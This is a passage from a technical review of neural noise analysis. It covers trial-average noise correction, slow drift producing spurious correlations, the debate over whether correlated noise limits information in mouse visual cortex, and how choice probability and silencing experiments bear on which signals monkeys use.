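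Many recent models combine these ideas. *Targeted V1 comodulation supports task-adaptive sensory decisions*, for example, gives each V1 neuron a response to the stimulus, multiplies it by a shared gain that affects some neurons more than others, and adds independent Poisson noise. *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* treats the gain as shared because wakefulness, reward and expectation would all likely affect many neurons at once.

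An invented neuron shows how much the choice of method matters. It has a mean count of 10 and a total variance of 28. The stimulus contributes 8, arousal contributes 6 and also affects neighbouring neurons, changes in the neuron's own excitability contribute 4, and Poisson spiking contributes 10. Arousal and excitability both act as gains, and other neurons respond to the same stimuli. With unlimited data, the methods would give:

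| Method | Variance explained | Variance counted as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability or cvPCA | 8 (stimulus) | 20 |
| Modulated Poisson model | 8 (stimulus) and 10 (gain) | 10 |
| Shared variance component analysis | 14 (stimulus and arousal together) | 14 |
| Factor analysis | 8 (stimulus) and 6 (shared factor) | 14 |

All these answers are correct by their own definitions, and longer recordings would not make them agree. Reporting that some percentage of a neuron's variability is noise therefore means little without also reporting the method.

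### Why trial averages still contain noise

Neuroscientists often average the repeats of each stimulus and analyse the averages as if they were pure signal. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, show what goes wrong. They treat every response as the sum of a signal, drawn once for each stimulus, and noise, drawn afresh on each trial. Averaging t independent trials leaves the signal as it was and divides the noise covariance by t:

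covariance of trial averages = signal covariance + noise covariance / t

Suppose two neurons have unrelated tuning. Each has a signal variance of 4, and their signal covariance is 0. Their noise has a variance of 10 and a covariance of 8, as in the worked example. With four repeats, their average responses have a variance of 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and a covariance of 2, which gives a correlation of 0.31. An experimenter would probably mistake this correlation for similar tuning. With 40 repeats, it falls to 0.05.

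The correction is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Kay and colleagues measure the covariance of single trials around the average for each stimulus, then average the results over stimuli. In the example this gives 8, and subtracting 8/4 from the measured covariance of 2 leaves the correct answer, 0. With limited data, the subtraction can give some pattern of activity a negative variance, which is impossible. When that happens, their algorithm moves to the nearest valid covariance matrix, adjusts the noise estimate to match, and repeats these steps until both estimates stop changing. It also shrinks the covariances towards zero, using held-out data to choose the amount. The shrinkage adds a small bias but makes the estimates vary much less. The method improves the estimate of how signals are distributed across stimuli, but not of the response to any one stimulus.

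Noise that remains after averaging over trials can make a population's activity look more complex than it is. A common measure of complexity is effective dimensionality, which is the square of the summed variances of the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. If the signal varies along only one pattern, with a variance of 10, its effective dimensionality is 1. If there are four neurons and the remaining noise has a variance of 2 along every pattern, the variances become 12, 2, 2 and 2, and the effective dimensionality is 18²/156 = 2.1. Ten times as many trials would reduce the noise variance to 0.2 and the effective dimensionality to 1.1.

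Kay and colleagues found a similar difference in brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes, each up to three times. In a region that responds strongly to faces, trial averages had an effective dimensionality of 4 to 10, depending on the person, compared with 2 to 4 for the corrected signal and 9 to 18 for the noise. As a check, they compared how the main signal pattern ordered 515 images that all eight people had seen. The order was more consistent across people after the correction, as expected if the correction removes noise that differs between people.

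Using too few stimuli causes the opposite error. The average responses to five stimuli can vary along at most four patterns, however many the brain uses. In simulations by Kay and colleagues, every method was biased when there were few stimuli, and adding repeats could not make up for this. They recommend more stimuli over more repeats for measuring signal covariance, whereas an experimenter who wanted to measure the response to each stimulus accurately would add repeats.

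Kay and colleagues assume that the noise doesn't depend on the signal, but they say this clearly fails for spikes. A fluctuating gain violates the assumption because it makes the noise grow with the response. The subtraction is still valid, because the noise term in the law of total covariance is an average over stimuli. But the resulting noise matrix may not describe the noise for any particular stimulus.

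### When trials hardly repeat

Repeated trials are becoming scarce. Experimenters increasingly use large sets of natural images, sometimes with only two trials per image, or let animals behave freely, in which case no two moments are the same. The number of neurons they record has also grown faster than the number of trials. Williams and Linderman give the example of estimating correlations among about 1,000 neurons from only 600 trials.

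Whether this is feasible depends on the structure of the noise. Williams and Linderman cite a statistical result that the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to d log N, where N is the number of neurons and d is their total variance divided by the variance along the strongest pattern. For 1,000 independent neurons, each with a variance of 1, d is 1,000. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, the strongest pattern has a variance of about 101 and d falls to about 10. The experimenter then needs about a hundredth as many trials for the same accuracy relative to the strongest pattern.

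One approach is to assume that each trial scales a fixed pattern of activity up or down. Neuron n has an expected spike count of u_n × v_k on trial k, where u_n is the neuron's usual response and v_k is the trial's gain. For 1,000 neurons and 600 trials, this replaces 600,000 separate rates with 1,600 numbers. Adding more patterns allows different groups of neurons to have different gains. If all the numbers must be zero or positive, the patterns are often unique, which avoids the rotation problem. Williams and Linderman describe an analysis of retinal neurons in which patterns found this way matched the separately measured locations of the cells that supplied the neurons' input, whereas PCA mixed those cells together.

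Neural responses can vary in timing as well as strength from trial to trial. If an animal starts a movement a little earlier on some trials, averaging blurs the response, and the blur looks like noise. Time-warping models stretch or compress each trial until the population's activity lines up across trials. In rat motor cortex, this revealed spikes recurring about seven times a second, a rhythm that had been hidden when trials were aligned to the lever press. The rhythm appeared even in a neuron left out when fitting the warping, so it was not simply a product of the fit.

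Tensor factorisation describes a recording as a few groups of neurons, each with a time course within the trial and a strength that changes from trial to trial. In one set of recordings from mouse prefrontal cortex, it matched PCA's accuracy almost exactly with a hundredth of the parameters.

Without repeated trials, the experimenter has to predict the signal from a model, and the analysis counts any signal the model misses as noise. Kay and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer them. For example, if a neuron has two preferred orientations and the researcher fits a tuning curve with one peak, the second peak will look like trial-to-trial variability. It may also look like shared variability if neighbouring neurons have the same second peak.

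### Slow drift and false relationships

Most of these methods treat trials as independent, but neurons' responsiveness often drifts over minutes. In one set of V1 recordings that Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli analysed, 185 of 379 neurons had gains that were still positively correlated with their own values two minutes earlier. Two quantities that both drift will often appear correlated even if they are unrelated. Statisticians call these nonsense correlations, and Kenneth Harris warned neuroscientists about them in 2020.

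*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed how serious the problem can be. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, track how much reward an animal expects from each of two actions. These studies estimated the two expectations from the animal's choices, then tested whether each neuron's spike count followed exactly one of them. By chance alone, slightly under 10% of neurons should pass this test.

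Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, and 42% passed, the same rate as for simulated neurons that tracked expected reward. They then paired real recordings with reward expectations from unrelated simulations. The pass rate was 36% for neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% for auditory neurons in anaesthetised rats, and 43% for neurons from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

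The test fails because neighbouring trials repeat much of the same information. If two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.95 from one trial to the next, then by a standard approximation 400 trials are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The correlation between the two series will typically be about 0.22, positive or negative, but a test that assumes 400 independent trials treats anything beyond 0.1 as significant. Running more trials doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold for significance falls along with the typical chance correlation. For neurons whose activity follows a random walk, more trials raise the false positive rate.

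Shuffling the trials within a session doesn't solve the problem either, because it destroys the drift that the comparison needs to preserve. Holding out random trials is also weak, because each held-out trial shares its drift with the training trials around it. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein instead compared each neuron's activity with the reward expectations from its own session and from many other sessions. If a neuron really tracks expected reward, its activity should be more strongly related to the expectations from its own session. In recordings where an earlier study had reported such neurons, the standard regression identified 32% of neurons and the new test only 3.6%. The new test is less sensitive, detecting 29% of the simulated neurons that really tracked reward compared with 42% for the regression, but this difference is far too small to explain the drop.

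The same problem arises when behaviour is used to explain variability. Running speed and pupil size change slowly over a session, and so does neural activity, so the two can correlate even when they are unrelated. Before attributing part of a neuron's variance to an animal's movements, an experimenter should check how much of that variance movements from a different session would explain.

Drift also affects measurements of the signal itself. *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (Raju, 2026) examined 39 recording sessions from ten mice. For each brain area, Raju measured the difference between the average responses to each pair of stimuli, separately in two halves of the trials, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation averaged 0.040. It would have been low anyway because each calculation used only ten neurons and two repeats per half, but simulated sessions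 with the same average responses and the same noise in random order gave an expected correlation of 0.110.

Two further comparisons suggest that trial order matters. The halves agreed better when each mixed early and late trials than when one half was early and the other late. Agreement also declined steadily as the compared trials were further apart in the session. Raju could not identify the cause, which might be arousal, learning, adaptation or electrode movement.

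Drift can therefore make even the correction for noise in trial averages too small. Suppose a neuron's noise has a variance of 10, and an experimenter runs the four repeats of each stimulus close together, so that their noise has a correlation of 0.2. Averaging then leaves a noise variance of 10 × (0.8/4 + 0.2) = 4, rather than the 2.5 that independent noise would leave. The variance within each group of repeats is only 8, so the correction subtracts 8/4 = 2, and the remaining 2 counts as signal. Presenting the stimuli in random order largely prevents this, because the drift then affects them all about equally and appears as trial-to-trial variability.

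## Whether shared noise caps the information in large populations

Neuroscientists disagree about whether information about a stimulus levels off or keeps growing as they record more neurons, and some have drawn different conclusions from the same recordings. Most of the tests have used mouse V1.

The retina sends limited information, so the information in V1 must have a ceiling. The dispute is about whether V1 has enough neurons to get close to it. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations*, cite estimates of 283,000 to 655,500 neurons for mouse V1. The largest recording in this dispute had about 50,000, so every answer depends on extrapolation.

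### Why a growth curve is not enough

Suppose a population's information equals the square root of its number of neurons, so that it never stops growing. An experimenter who records 400 neurons measures 14.1 units of information in half of them and 20 in all of them. To describe a ceiling, researchers usually take the formula for differential correlations and assume that, without them, each of the N neurons would add the same amount of information, c:

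1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I_max

where I_max is the ceiling. Fitted to those two measurements, the formula predicts 17.6 units for 300 neurons. The true figure is 17.3, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. But the formula also puts the ceiling at 34 units, and this population would pass 34 with fewer than 1,200 neurons.

The formula is wrong because it assumes that c is constant. Other kinds of correlation can make each new neuron add less information than the last without ever limiting the total, and the experimenter then mistakes this slowdown for a limit. A small recording can also hide a real limit, because information grows almost linearly with the number of neurons when it is far below the limit.

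### Evidence for a ceiling

In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) built a microscope with 16 laser beams and imaged 1,031 to 2,191 neurons at once in each of five mice. The mice watched moving gratings tilted 30 degrees left or right of vertical. The 217 to 332 usable trials per grating were too few to estimate the full covariance matrix, so the researchers compressed each response to the five dimensions that best separated the gratings. They then calculated d′, the distance between the two mean responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The square of d′, which is proportional to linear Fisher information, levelled off at around 1,000 neurons but rose linearly when they shuffled the trials.

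The strongest direction of noise was about ten times as large as any other, but it was almost perpendicular to the signal, so it removed little information. The limit came mainly from the third-strongest direction. In five more mice, which saw gratings tilted by only 6 degrees either way (12 degrees apart), d′ levelled off at about 2.5. The typical error at that level would be 12/2.5 = 4.8 degrees. That is close to behavioural estimates of mouse eyesight, although Rumyantsev and colleagues think the closeness of the match is probably luck.

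Kafashan and colleagues recorded fewer neurons, 273 to 386 at a time in four mice, and extrapolated. They showed the mice faint gratings drifting in eight directions and fitted the formula above to the responses. A ceiling fitted better than unlimited growth in almost every comparison, and a constant c fitted better than the alternatives they tried. They estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information, with 48,000 as a cautious figure. In two further mice, they raised the contrast of the gratings. This increased the information in the recorded neurons in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling also rose in three of them, as expected if the ceiling depends on the input from the eye. But 48,000 neurons is more than a hundred times as many as they recorded. They acknowledge that growth could speed up again beyond the range they measured, and that only a recording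 of every neuron could rule this out.

Montijn, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Strong information-limiting correlations in early visual areas*, examined the geometry of the noise rather than how information grows with population size. Strong differential correlations add so much noise along the signal direction, f′, that f′ should lie mostly within the few directions of greatest noise. They found signs of this in V1 of awake macaques, consistent with a discrimination threshold of 0.47 to 1.20 degrees. Behavioural thresholds are typically 1 to 2 degrees, which suggests that monkeys use most of the information in V1.

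### Neurons that outperform the mouse

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice. In their most demanding test, they showed gratings oriented between 43 and 47 degrees and used a linear decoder to classify each as above or below 45. With around 1,000 trials per degree, the decoder's threshold in V1 was 0.35 degrees, almost 100 times finer than mice manage in behavioural experiments. It did about as well in higher visual areas, so the information evidently gets beyond V1.

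If the threshold is the angle at which the decoder is right 75% of the time, 0.35 degrees corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 degrees. That is incompatible with a general limit of 4.8 degrees on the precision of mouse V1. It doesn't rule out a limit at some smaller error, though the decoder was still improving when it had used all the recorded neurons.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Rumyantsev and colleagues saw a plateau and Stringer and colleagues did not. Marius Pachitariu, who worked on the 2021 study, told Janelia, his research institute, that the other teams had recorded smaller populations, and that more neurons and more stimuli allow finer measurements. Larger gratings can also help, because the neurons that respond to them share less of their input. Kafashan and colleagues suggest that slow scanning could also explain the difference. The 2021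 recordings scanned each neuron only about three times a second, which adds measurement noise to each neuron's signal separately, so it takes more neurons for information to level off, even if the ceiling is the same.

### Two power laws and a critical exponent

Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with closely spaced gratings, which contained 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. They defined the signal as the difference between the average responses to gratings above and below 45 degrees. Then they measured how the noise, and its alignment with the signal, changed with the number of neurons they randomly sampled.

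The squared length of the signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. Moosavi and colleagues found one power law for the noise variance along each direction and another for that direction's share of the signal:

noise variance along the i-th strongest direction ∝ N / i^(1+α)

share of the signal along that direction ∝ (its noise variance)^γ

In one mouse, α was 0.164, so the tenth direction had about a fifteenth of the variance of the first. The exponent γ was 1.415, so the noisiest directions also contained most of the signal. Montijn and colleagues looked for this alignment, but Moosavi and colleagues show that it is not enough to cap the information.

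Along any one of the leading directions, signal and noise both grow with N, so the information in that direction levels off. But larger populations also have more directions. Dividing the squared signal along the i-th direction by the noise variance shows that it contributes linear Fisher information in proportion to

1 / i^((1+α)(γ−1))

The sum of these contributions converges only if the exponent is greater than 1, which requires γ to be greater than (2+α)/(1+α), or 1.859 for this mouse. The measured γ of 1.415 gives an exponent of 0.48, so the contributions shrink too slowly for the sum to converge. The table compares this mouse with a population in which γ is 2, with the information in the first direction set to 1 unit.

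| Noise directions included | Total information if γ = 1.415 | Total information if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.7 |

In the large-population limit, this mouse's information grows as N^0.517, so ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much information. Noise correlations still make the code redundant, since the increase would be tenfold if the neurons were independent. The other four mice gave similar results. After correction for the bias from the limited number of trials, γ averaged 1.26 and the critical value 1.91, and γ was below the critical value in every mouse.

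If the power law continued from 20,000 neurons to 400,000, information would increase nearly fivefold. Under the earlier estimate from Kafashan and colleagues, it would already be close to its maximum at 48,000 neurons.

Moosavi and colleagues also tested the method that Rumyantsev and colleagues had used. They simulated a population with no ceiling on its information, compressed its responses to a few dimensions, and still found a plateau. This considerably weakens Rumyantsev and colleagues' 2020 result, since a plateau was its main evidence.

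### How the power laws could miss a ceiling

The power laws are an assumption about neurons that nobody recorded. Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from samples of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, because estimating a covariance matrix for all 20,000 would need far more trials. A weak differential correlation might barely affect samples of that size.

Suppose the information without differential correlations follows the power law and reaches 4 per square degree at 20,000 neurons, for a typical error of 0.5 degrees. Differential noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 degrees would cap the information at about 15 per square degree. It would lower the information by only 8% at 2,500 neurons and by 21% at 20,000. An experimenter could fit a power law well to the smaller samples and wrongly predict that information grows without limit.

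The grouping of trials may provide a real example of differential noise. Each group covers two degrees of orientation, and the formula counts any deviation from the group's average response as noise. Some of that deviation occurs because the gratings in a group have different orientations, such as 43.2 and 44.8 degrees. Orientations spread evenly over two degrees have a variance of 1/3 of a square degree, so these differences act like false tilts from the retina, adding differential noise with ε = 1/3.

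Unless another step removed this variation, the information measured this way cannot exceed 3 per square degree, yet under the fitted power laws it would grow without limit. This ceiling would come from the grouping, so it isn't evidence for or against a ceiling in V1 itself. But it suggests that the method can miss a ceiling that exists.

### Splitting the population in half

Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, tried to measure differential noise without extrapolating a growth curve. They divide the recorded neurons at random into two halves, train a decoder on each, and compare the two decoders' errors on the same trials. If δ is an error that all the neurons share, and φ₁ and φ₂ are errors private to each half, the decoders' errors are

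X₁ = δ + φ₁ and X₂ = δ + φ₂

If the three parts are independent, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ equals the variance of δ. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 1 and each half's private error has a variance of 4. The covariance is then 1, but the average of the two estimates has a variance of 1 + 4/2 = 3, so judging the ceiling from the variance of the average would overestimate the shared noise by a factor of three.

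In simulations, the method recovered shared noise that Le and Wei added to the stimulus, and gave estimates near zero when the neurons shared only a fluctuating gain. They then applied it to neurons that track which way a mouse's head is pointing. Theorists often model these neurons as a ring on which a bump of activity can drift, and drift would change a decoder's output in the same way as a turn of the head. The estimated shared noise was about 8 degrees and consistent across sessions, even though each session had only 100 to 200 neurons.

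In mouse V1 the estimates were much smaller. Le and Wei used the same 2021 recordings as Moosavi and colleagues, plus others from that study with gratings of all orientations. The shared noise had a standard deviation of 0.82 degrees for gratings of all orientations and 0.26 degrees for the closely spaced ones. They concluded that V1 has a small but real amount of information-limiting noise.

*eLife* published *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes* with three reviews, and its editors called the study valuable but the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete. The reviewers liked the idea, but their main concern was the assumption that φ₁ and φ₂ are independent. One pointed out that a fluctuation might affect both halves of a smaller population even if a very large population could average it out. Both decoders also learn from the same trials,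 so if the animal happened to be more alert during training trials with one stimulus, both would adjust their weights to that coincidence and later make similar mistakes.

Another reviewer asked why the estimate depended on the number of trials. When Le and Wei used fewer of the trials with closely spaced gratings, their estimate for the same neurons rose from 0.26 to about 0.6 degrees. The estimate of 0.82 degrees for gratings of all orientations came from only about 12 trials per degree, so it might also fall with more data. Le and Wei suggest that the noise itself might differ between the two experiments, for instance because the visual system adapts to a narrow range of stimuli.

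Shared errors can also come from a poor decoder. Stringer and colleagues had split their neurons in half and decoded each half with a method that ignores noise correlations. The two halves' errors had a correlation of 0.65, and decoding from all the neurons gave an error of 2.3 degrees. By Le and Wei's reasoning, about 2 degrees of that error would be unavoidable. But a linear decoder that took correlations into account reduced the full population's error to 1.0 degree. Le and Wei used this kind of decoder for V1, but a better one might reduce the shared error further.

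### Whether the two results conflict

The two 2026 analyses don't necessarily contradict each other, because a population without a ceiling would also produce shared errors. Suppose the best decoder for all the neurons has an error variance of 1. If information grows as N^0.517, the best decoder for each half of the neurons has an error variance of 2^0.517 = 1.43. Averaging the two halves' estimates gives a variance of (1.43 + C)/2, where C is the covariance of their errors. This variance can't be below 1, the best possible for the whole population, so C must be at least 0.57. Le and Wei's method would therefore detect a good deal of information-limiting noise in a population that has none in the strict sense.

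If information has a ceiling, the covariance should settle at a fixed value as the number of neurons grows, rather than keep shrinking as the power law predicts. Le and Wei's results for gratings of all orientations allow a rough check. Their estimate fell from about 1 degree with a tenth of the neurons to 0.82 with all of them, whereas the power law predicts a fall to about 0.55. This favours a ceiling, but only weakly, because having too few trials could also have kept the estimate from falling further.

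A better experiment would repeat exactly two orientations thousands of times, so that differences between stimuli could not be mistaken for noise. The experimenter would train the two decoders on separate sets of trials, as one reviewer recommended, and test them on a third. The experimenter would also vary the number of neurons and the number of trials independently.

The experiment should also include a known limit on information. In some blocks of trials, the experimenter could tilt each grating by a small random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and leave those tilts out of the analysis. If V1's own shared noise is 0.26 degrees, the estimate should rise to √(0.26² + 0.3²) = 0.40 degrees. If a method showed information growing without limit in those blocks, the same result without the added tilt could not be trusted. Passing this test would still leave some doubt about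 the unrecorded neurons.

### Information in the quiet directions

Both sides have found that the directions with the most variance can carry little of the information. Suppose a signal has a component of 3 along a direction with a noise variance of 100, and a component of 0.5 along a direction with a noise variance of 0.5. The first direction contributes 3²/100 = 0.09 to the linear Fisher information, and the second contributes 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5. Keeping only the first direction would retain 99.5% of the noise variance but only 15% of the information.

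The effect in real recordings is less extreme but still large. Kafashan and colleagues found that 38% of the available dimensions captured 90% of the noise variance in mouse V1 but contained only 59% of the information. Recovering 90% of the information took 87% of the dimensions. The signal was mostly aligned with the few noisiest dimensions, but the less noisy ones together contributed much of the information because they had little signal but even less noise.

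Rumyantsev and colleagues kept only five dimensions because adding more made their decoder worse. With a few hundred trials, directions with little variance are hard to estimate. Limited data also tends to make small noise variances look even smaller, and dividing by an underestimated variance exaggerates the information. Keeping these directions therefore helps only if the experimenter has enough trials to measure them and tests the decoder on trials it has not seen.

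## Whether the brain uses what a decoder can read

If a decoder can distinguish orientations from mouse V1 activity far more finely than mice do in behavioural experiments, most of that information may never reach the mouse's decision, or the experiments may underestimate the mouse's ability. A better decoder won't show which explanation is right.

To find out which neural signals an animal uses, researchers either look for neurons whose trial-to-trial variability predicts its choices or perturb neural activity. The two methods sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same brain area.

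### Neurons that predict choices

A monkey that repeatedly sees the same very weak motion will report one direction on some trials and the opposite direction on others. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996), Britten, Newsome and colleagues tested whether the variability of MT neurons correlates with these choices. They measured choice probability, which is how often a neuron fired more on a trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a trial with the same stimulus where it chose the opposite direction.

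Suppose a neuron that prefers rightward motion fires 8, 10 and 12 spikes on three trials when the monkey chooses "right", and 7, 9 and 11 on three trials when it chooses "left". If each "right" trial is paired with each "left" trial, the "right" trial has the higher count in six of the nine pairs, so the choice probability is 6/9, or about 0.67. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's spike count doesn't predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

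Across 299 neurons from four monkeys, the average choice probability was near 0.55. The neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction. The effect is small, but it is surprising that single neurons predict the choice at all when the monkey has so many neurons.

The relationship between the neuron's firing and the monkey's choice did not change significantly when identical dots were replayed on each trial, which suggests that it did not come from the chance differences in motion that normally occurred between trials. The relationship disappeared when the dots moved out of the region that drove the neuron, and it weakened when the monkey had to judge directions that the neuron could barely distinguish. The difference in firing between trials with different choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the neuron's response, then stayed constant.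 Britten and colleagues argued that feedback from the decision would have built up gradually, and concluded that variability in MT helps to cause the choices.

### A neuron that nothing reads

Choice probability can be well above 0.5 in a neuron that has no influence on the choice. Suppose two neurons both prefer rightward motion, and the monkey chooses "right" whenever neuron 1 fires more than its average. Neuron 2 has no influence on the choice, but its noise correlation with neuron 1 is 0.5.

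To find neuron 2's choice probability, we need its choice correlation, C, which is the correlation between its count and the quantity the monkey judges. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and evenly split choices,

choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan(C / √(2 − C²))

The monkey bases its choice only on neuron 1's count, so neuron 2 has C = 0.5 and a choice probability of 0.73. That is much higher than the average in MT, although removing neuron 2 would not change the monkey's choices.

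The brain can also use a neuron whose choice probability is at chance. In an earlier example, neuron 2 didn't respond to the stimulus, but the best decoder subtracted half of its count from neuron 1's to cancel their shared noise. If both variances are 1 and the neurons' covariance is 0.5, neuron 2's covariance with the decoder's output is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If the monkey used this decoder, neuron 2's choice probability would be exactly 0.5, but silencing it would raise the variance of the monkey's estimate from 0.75 to 1.

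In larger pools, the neurons that the brain reads are hard to tell from their neighbours by choice probability. If the monkey averages the responses of 100 identical neurons with noise correlations of 0.12, each neuron has a choice probability of 0.66. A neuron outside the pool with the same correlation to every member has a choice probability of 0.65. Noise added at the decision stage would lower both figures.

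### Choice signals that come back from the decision

Besides shared noise, Macke and Nienborg's explanations for choice probabilities in *Choice signals in sensory cortex* include feedback from the choice to the neuron and a common input that affects both. The kind of feedback that Bondy and colleagues inferred in V1 could produce choice probabilities without V1 causing the choice.

Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron’s causal effect*, looked for feedback in V2 using stimuli that varied randomly during each trial. This variation let them measure how much the stimulus at each moment influenced the monkey's choice. If V2 neurons affect the choice by the same route as the stimulus, their noise should influence the choice most when the stimulus does. Instead, the stimulus's influence declined during the trial while choice-related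 activity grew. Gain also changed with the choice in a way that a purely causal model can't produce. Nienborg and Cumming concluded that attention-like signals from higher areas contribute to choice-related activity.

Early choice signals are harder to explain this way. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that in one monkey, choice signals in V2 appeared early and stayed roughly constant, as in MT, while those in V1 had a time course that suggested feedback. A review of 59 macaque studies also points to a mixture of feedforward and feedback signals. In *Reassessing Choice Probability*, Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026) combined 150 estimates from these studies and found that choice probability depended on how long the stimulus lasted, which they take as evidence against strictly feedforward models.

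Silencing the neurons gives more direct evidence. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, into MT or V4 while four monkeys judged motion or shapes. The local field potential, which mostly reflects input, persisted. Its fluctuations at 70 to 150 cycles per second predicted choices with a probability of 0.521 before the injection and 0.501, or chance, afterwards. At 30 to 70 cycles per second, the probability was 0.526 before and 0.521 afterwards.

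The silenced neurons could not have affected the choice, so the slower signal must have come from somewhere else. The faster signal depended on local spiking, as expected if the area helps cause the choice. A decoder could still identify the shape from the faster signal in V4 about as well as before (62% correct, compared with 63%), but fluctuations in that signal no longer predicted the monkey's choice.

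### Turning choice correlations into a test

Choice correlations are still useful if a theory predicts how large they should be. In 2015, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues worked out the prediction for an animal that reads its neurons as well as possible. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, give the derivation. If the brain estimates the stimulus with weights w, the choice correlation of neuron k is its covariance with that estimate, divided by the two standard deviations:

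C_k = (Qw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀQw))

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of neuron k's noise, and Q is the noise covariance matrix, as before. Multiplying the best weights, Q⁻¹f′, by Q leaves only the tuning-curve slopes, f′, so the top line no longer depends on the correlations:

C_k = (f′_k / σ_k) / √(f′ᵀQ⁻¹f′)

The numerator is now the neuron's own sensitivity, and the denominator is the sensitivity of the whole population, which the animal's behaviour should match. If a monkey can detect a 2-degree change in its direction of travel and a neuron alone could detect a 10-degree change, the neuron's choice correlation should be 2/10 = 0.2, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.59. An experimenter can check this one neuron at a time, without estimating a covariance matrix.

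The prediction that more sensitive neurons should have higher choice probabilities has some support. Pletenev and colleagues found this pattern both within and across studies, and Britten and colleagues found it clearly in two monkeys but not in the other two. The size of the effect in MT fits the prediction of ideal readout less well. Many MT neurons are about as sensitive as the monkey, so ideal readout would give them choice correlations near 1, but a choice probability of 0.55 corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11. Either the decision adds a lot of noise, or the comparison is unfair, for example because monkeys may not use the whole two seconds of motion over which the experimenters counted spikes.

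The test also bears on whether the information in a population is limited. If 10,000 independent neurons were equally informative and the brain read them perfectly, each would have a choice correlation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which would be almost impossible to detect. Measured values are much larger. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues conclude that either shared noise limits the information, or the brain reads mainly the noisiest directions and wastes most of the available information. Their conclusion assumes that the choice signals aren't feedback.

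The derivation also assumes that the brain adds up responses with fixed weights, that its estimates are right on average, and that the noise does not change with the stimulus. Fixed weights may be unrealistic, since the mice in Valente and colleagues' experiment seemed to rely more on neural signals that agreed with one another. Feedback is a more serious problem, because noisy feedback along the signal direction could make a poor readout look ideal, as Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*.

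Differential correlations also make the test easier to pass. Suppose the unavoidable shared noise has a variance of 1 and poor weights add another 0.1. The variance of the animal's estimate is then only 10% above the minimum, and the choice correlations will mostly follow the ideal pattern. Many different sets of weights would give nearly the same result, so passing the test suggests that the brain wastes little information but doesn't show which neurons it reads.

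Yang and colleagues extended the test to information that no weighted sum of responses can extract. Two monkeys saw a single tilted grating and judged whether it came from a narrow or a wide range of orientations. A large tilt in either direction suggests the wide range, so the size of a neuron's deviation, up or down, is more informative than an increase in its firing. The extended test replaces each neuron's count with quantities such as the square of its deviation or the product of two neurons' deviations. The formula is the same, except that it uses each quantity's sensitivity instead of each neuron's.

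In V1, the quantities that were more informative about the range also correlated more strongly with the monkeys' choices, and the correlations were close to those predicted. The readout's estimated efficiency was 96% in one monkey and 75% in the other. But the nonlinear information came from differences between the gratings. Shuffling trials with nearly the same orientation, which removed the noise correlations, left the pattern intact. Mixing trials with different orientations almost abolished it for squares and products. The experiment therefore supports efficient nonlinear readout, but it doesn't show that the brain reads information in noise correlations.

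### Stimulating and silencing

Perturbing neurons avoids the ambiguity about the direction of causation. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome reported passing small electrical currents through MT while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Neighbouring MT neurons tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak current can excite a group with similar tuning. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The direction of the shift is persuasive because a current that only disrupted vision would probably make the monkeys less accurate without favouring that direction.

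In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP is later in the visual pathway, and some of its neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as a monkey decides. Two monkeys judged motion and reported it by looking at one of two targets. The researchers first recorded neurons in both areas, then silenced each area with muscimol.

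| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT did, but the monkeys could do the task without LIP. The drug had clearly worked there. Electrode recordings showed that the neurons had stopped firing, and when the monkeys could look at either of two targets for a reward, they chose the one on the affected side less often. With MT silenced, performance recovered when the dots moved to a part of the screen that the silenced neurons didn't cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy or inattentive.

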